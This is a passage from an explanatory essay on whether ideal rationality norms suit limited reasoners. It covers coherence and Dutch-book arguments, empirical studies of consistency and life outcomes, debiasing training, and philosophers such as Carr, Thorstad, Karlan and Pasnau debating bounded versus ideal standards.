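Moving in a straight line from the first row to the third makes the person more accurate whether or not it rains, and reduces the certain loss at every step. The person could also become coherent by lowering only their credence in rain, as in the last row. This also protects them from the bookmaker, but makes them less accurate if it rains. In general, moving in a straight line towards any coherent credences reduces the certain loss. The move is sure to improve accuracy as well only if those credences are more accurate than the person's present ones in every possible case, as the nearest coherent ones are.

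These guarantees depend on how we measure accuracy and exploitability. The example measures accuracy by squared error and limits the bets, because without a limit a bookmaker could win any amount from any incoherent person. The choice of limit can change which of two people is more exploitable, so it may be unclear who is closer to the ideal. Suppose one person's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.2, and another person has ten unrelated pairs that each add up to 1.05. If the bookmaker can sell a $1 ticket on each claim and each negation, the first person loses 20 cents and the second loses 50 cents. If the tickets can have a total face value of only $1, the first loses 10 cents and the second loses 2.5 cents.

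The person also has to find the nearest coherent credences. This is easy for two claims, but for many logically connected claims, even checking whether a set of credences is coherent is NP-hard.

Daoust adds that someone may be unable to follow a direct route. In his example, Anna knows that A and B are independent and that the chance of both being true is 0.5. Her credences in A and B should therefore multiply to 0.5, and her credences in B and not-B should add up to 1. He measures how far she falls short by squaring each miss and adding the two squares. He supposes that her psychology allows only certain combinations of credences. The best she can do is 0.892 for A, 0.701 for B and 0.235 for not-B, which misses both requirements and gives a total of about 0.020. If she insisted that her credences in B and not-B add up to 1, the total would rise to about 0.025.

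So Anna comes closer to the ideal overall by violating a requirement she could have met. But Daoust chose Anna's psychological limits to illustrate the theorem, and we can't infer from the example how often real people face limits like these.

### Do coherent people do better?

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman compared how consistently people made choices with how wealthy they were. They asked 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel to make 25 investment choices. Each time, participants divided a budget between two accounts. Each account was equally likely to pay out, but only one would. The cost of putting money in each account changed between choices.

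The researchers scored how well each person's choices fitted a single ranking of the options. For example, you might have 12 points to spend on tokens for accounts X and Y. When X tokens cost 1 point and Y tokens cost 2, you buy 2 of X and 5 of Y. When the prices are reversed, you buy 5 of X and 2 of Y. Each time, you could have bought the other combination for 9 points and spent the remaining 3 on more tokens. If more tokens are always better, no single ranking fits both choices. The contradiction would disappear only if your budget fell below 9 points, so your score is 9/12, or 0.75. The average score in the experiment was 0.88, where 1 means complete consistency.

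People whose consistency scores were one standard deviation higher belonged to households with 15 to 19% more wealth, even after the researchers adjusted for income, education and family structure. The gap is substantial, but it doesn't show that consistency made people richer. Managing wealth may teach people to make consistent investment choices, and people who concentrate well may do better both in the experiment and with their savings.

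A high score also doesn't guarantee good choices. Someone who always put everything into account X would score a perfect 1, even when tokens for Y were much cheaper and just as likely to pay. Choi and colleagues therefore used a second score that penalises such choices.

Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff looked at a wider range of skills in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007). They gave 360 people from the Pittsburgh area seven tasks that tested, for example, whether they changed their answers when a question was reworded, were overconfident, or kept spending on a failing plan because of what they had already spent. The participants also reported which bad outcomes on a list had happened to them, from throwing out spoiled food to going bankrupt.

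People who did better on the tasks reported fewer bad outcomes. The correlation was about 0.3, so task scores accounted for a little under a tenth of the variation in outcomes. It remained significant after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and social background. However, people may have misremembered or hidden their bad outcomes, and some outcomes, such as bankruptcy, can result from bad luck. Several tasks also measured more than coherence. For example, someone can be coherent and still badly overconfident about their knowledge of facts.

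In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig reviewed the research and found little evidence that violating coherence norms such as transitivity makes people poorer, unhappier or less healthy. They think psychologists should judge people by how well they achieve their goals in a particular environment. Coherence alone isn't enough to achieve those goals. Someone in a desert who is 0.9 confident of rain every morning, and 0.1 confident that it will stay dry, is coherent but almost always wrong.

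People may also correct an incoherence once it starts to cost them money. In a 1990 experiment, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu found people whose choices between two bets conflicted with the prices they put on them, then took money from them through a circle of trades, as in a money pump. Participants then reversed their preferences much less often. Incoherence that nobody exploits may therefore persist because it does little harm.

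The two sets of findings are compatible. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig asked for evidence that incoherence itself causes harm, and a correlation between consistent choices and wealth can't provide it. But few experiments on incoherence follow what happens to people afterwards, so a review of them could easily miss a real effect. The correlations make it plausible that whatever helps people do well on these tasks also helps them in life. This may be patience or attention, though, and making someone's preferences more consistent might not improve either.

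### Training people out of their biases

An experiment that changes how people reason avoids some of these problems. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single training session could reduce six biases, including anchoring, confirmation bias and the tendency to think oneself less biased than others. Some participants watched an instructional video. Others played a computer game in which they made judgements, received feedback on their biases and practised avoiding them.

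The researchers tested participants before the training, immediately afterwards and at least two months later. The games reduced measured bias by at least 31% at first and at least 23% at the later test. The videos reduced it by at least 18% at first and at least 19% later. This is good evidence that people can learn to avoid these biases and remember how. But the test questions were of the kinds that the training had prepared people for, and participants knew they were in a study of their judgement.

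In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge gave 290 graduate students training against confirmation bias. For their courses, the students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without being told it was connected to the training. Some happened to do the training first and others the case first. Those who trained first were 29% less likely to choose the worse solution, which ignored the evidence against a first impression.

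Even this was a classroom exercise with one better answer, and it doesn't show whether the students made better decisions in their careers. Training against one bias may also disturb a useful balance with another, as in the example of the manager. A test of whether training helps people overall would have to measure the results of their decisions, not just their biases.

### Rules for people who make mistakes

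Some good habits make sense only for people who make mistakes. Schwarz points out in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology* that a perfect reasoner would waste its time by checking its calculation of a restaurant bill, since it never gets one wrong. But suppose one in twenty of your sums is wrong, a mistake loses you $10, and checking takes time worth 20 cents. Checking saves you 50 cents on average, so it is worth doing. If you skipped it to imitate the perfect reasoner, you would be 30 cents worse off on average.

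In *Second best epistemology* (2019), the philosopher Joshua DiPaolo distinguishes norms of perfection, which describe how agents would have to behave to be perfect, from norms of compensation, such as "check your sums", which tell imperfect agents how to make up for their imperfections. He thinks the rule that we should take our fallibility into account is a norm of compensation, and that this explains why it seems to conflict with other rules. For example, a valid proof may give you reason to be certain of a theorem, but knowing that you often make mistakes in proofs gives you reason to be less certain.

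Karlan's *On non-ideal individual epistemology* argues that "get as close to the ideal as you can" is poor advice on how to reason. Someone who tried to apply Bayes' rule to all their evidence would usually not finish, and so would get no answer, when a simple heuristic would have given them a fairly reliable one. Since we know this in advance, it is odd to recommend the harder method to someone who wants to know more about the world. Karlan acknowledges that the ideal is attractive in one way, because a person who follows it gets things right for the right reasons. Nobody would train for a video game tournament by pressing buttons at random, even though a novice can win a fight that way.

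Many philosophers make the related objection that people can't be obliged to do what they are unable to do ("ought" implies "can"). Christopher Cherniak applied this principle to the consistency of beliefs in 1986. A set of 140 logically independent beliefs has 2^140 possible combinations of true and false, or about 1.4 × 10^42. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check 140 beliefs for consistency. Some philosophers conclude that people shouldn't be held to a standard of complete consistency.

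Carr replies in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* that what a person can do depends on which circumstances we treat as fixed. Suppose Kerry's library books are due at 6 o'clock. She ought to return them by then, but if it is 5.40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both are true, because the second takes her lateness as given. Similarly, a person ought never to lose evidence, but if they have forgotten some, their credences ought to fit what they remember. On this view, the rules for perfect and imperfect reasoners belong to a single system.

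People don't treat every inability as an excuse for irrationality. People with somatoparaphrenia believe that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else, and proof doesn't change their minds. In one sense they can't believe otherwise, but Carr considers their belief clearly irrational. Someone who relies on "ought implies can" therefore has to say which limitations excuse people.

### What an unattainable standard is for

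Carr thinks there is no principled way to separate the limitations we excuse from the ones we don't. We excuse people for limited memory and slow thinking, but not for wishful thinking or overrating their own driving. The difference can't be that only the first group is universal, because most people are also prone to wishful thinking. It also can't be that people can improve only on the second group, because practice improves memory and logical ability too. She concludes that we could always have drawn the line elsewhere, so its position depends on convention or on the context of the conversation.

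Carr thinks convention also affects which ways of reasoning we accept. Someone might look at the basic axioms of arithmetic and immediately infer that every whole number is the sum of four squares, as 7 is the sum of 4, 1, 1 and 1. The inference is valid, so it can never lead from truth to falsehood, but most of us would still call it a lucky guess. To explain this, she draws on the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, who argues that people need to trust what others tell them, so it helps if everyone reasons by the same rules. Limited minds can share only a small set of rules, and since many sets would do equally well, the choice between them is a convention, like driving on the left.

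None of this affects a perfect reasoner, which can use every valid rule and has no limitations that need excusing. Carr therefore argues that only ideal norms are "normatively robust", meaning that they don't depend on convention or, in any serious way, on context. To understand what good reasoning fundamentally is, we have to study the ideal.

Carr's defence includes several concessions. She accepts that imperfect people may do worse by getting as close to the ideal as they can. She also thinks imperfect reasoners are worth studying, and says this requires psychology and facts about our conventions as well as a theory of the ideal. One of her arguments may even threaten the ideal itself. She suggests that there may be several equally good ways of learning from experience, and that a community may have to settle on one by convention. Perfect reasoners would face the same choice, as the two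 AIXIs with different starting credences illustrate. Carr says she isn't fully convinced by this argument, and that any of her others would be enough to support her view.

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, defends standards for limited reasoners against both charges. He grants that Dogramaci's view makes rationality conventional, but points out that people who study bounded rationality don't have to accept that view. They can hold, for instance, that a person should reason in whatever way makes their beliefs most accurate given their limits, which is a standard that doesn't depend on convention.

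Thorstad proposes that we decide which limits excuse an error by holding fixed a person's cognitive architecture, the features of their mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. Working memory capacity is part of the architecture, so nobody is irrational for failing to keep twenty things in mind. There is no such excuse for forgetting a partner's birthday, using an unreliable heuristic or overrating one's driving, because a mind with the same architecture could have done otherwise. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the architecture is the machine, and the person's reasoning is the program we evaluate.

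This gives a principled answer for most of Carr's examples and allows for differences in ability between people. Its implications for somatoparaphrenia are less clear. If brain damage has permanently changed how a patient's mind works, the delusion may count as a result of the architecture, and the theory would then excuse a belief that seems plainly irrational. Thorstad admits that he can't draw a perfectly sharp line and that implicit biases are a hard case. He compares the problem to distinguishing blameworthy from blameless ignorance, a distinction most philosophers accept without agreeing where it lies. He says he isn't arguing against the need for a theory of ideal reasoners, though he is sympathetic to the view that there is only one kind of rationality, which takes our limits into account. Karlan, who favours limited standards, accepts that Carr's challenge still needs an answer and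 thinks Thorstad's work offers hope of one.

Both sides so far assume that the ideal reasoner has no cognitive limits. Pasnau (2013), in *Epistemology Idealized*, prefers an ideal that describes the best position a human being could hope to reach, given our powers and the kind of world we live in. He finds this approach in Aristotle, who thought that perfect knowledge of a fact meant deriving it from necessary principles that explain why it is true. You can know that vines shed their leaves by watching them, but to know it perfectly you would have to derive it from the nature of the vine. Aristotle's writings seem to contain no complete example of such knowledge. Pasnau thinks this makes sense if Aristotle was describing a goal, and accepts that it is extremely difficult to reach.

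A human ideal avoids the complaint that the standard is meant for gods, but Thorstad doubts that we can use it to decide how to reason in ordinary situations. People could often search their memories thoroughly before making a judgement, so the human ideal presumably includes a thorough search. Yet when time is short, it may be best to rely on a single remembered example, which is about as far from that ideal as possible. To explain why this is reasonable, we have to weigh the value of accuracy against the time that thinking takes, and Thorstad thinks the ideal adds little once we have done so.

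Defenders of the perfect reasoner can still compare it to the frictionless plane. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physicists later add friction and regard the result as a better theory, while many philosophers treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final.

The philosopher Cliff Hooker argued in 1994 that some idealisations can't be corrected by adding detail, because they leave out something essential. A standard example is a fluid with no viscosity. In theory, a ball moving steadily through it meets no resistance, but in a real fluid the resistance is considerable even when the viscosity is very small. Hooker reads Cherniak as saying that traditional theories of rationality have the same defect. If thinking takes even a little time, a reasoner needs a way to decide what to think about, when to stop and whether to check the answer. The theory of the perfect reasoner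 doesn't include one, because a reasoner whose thinking takes no time doesn't need it.

*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) replies to Carr, arguing that anyone who wants robust norms must confirm that the main results about idealised agents also hold in other settings. This differs from Carr's requirement, because a norm could be free of convention and still apply only to perfect reasoners. The paper also claims that understanding the fundamental nature of good reasoning requires theories of imperfect agents, which Carr denies. Good's theorem on free information illustrates why results need to be checked in other settings, since it holds for a perfectly rational agent deciding alone but fails for Bénabou and Tirole's weak-willed student.
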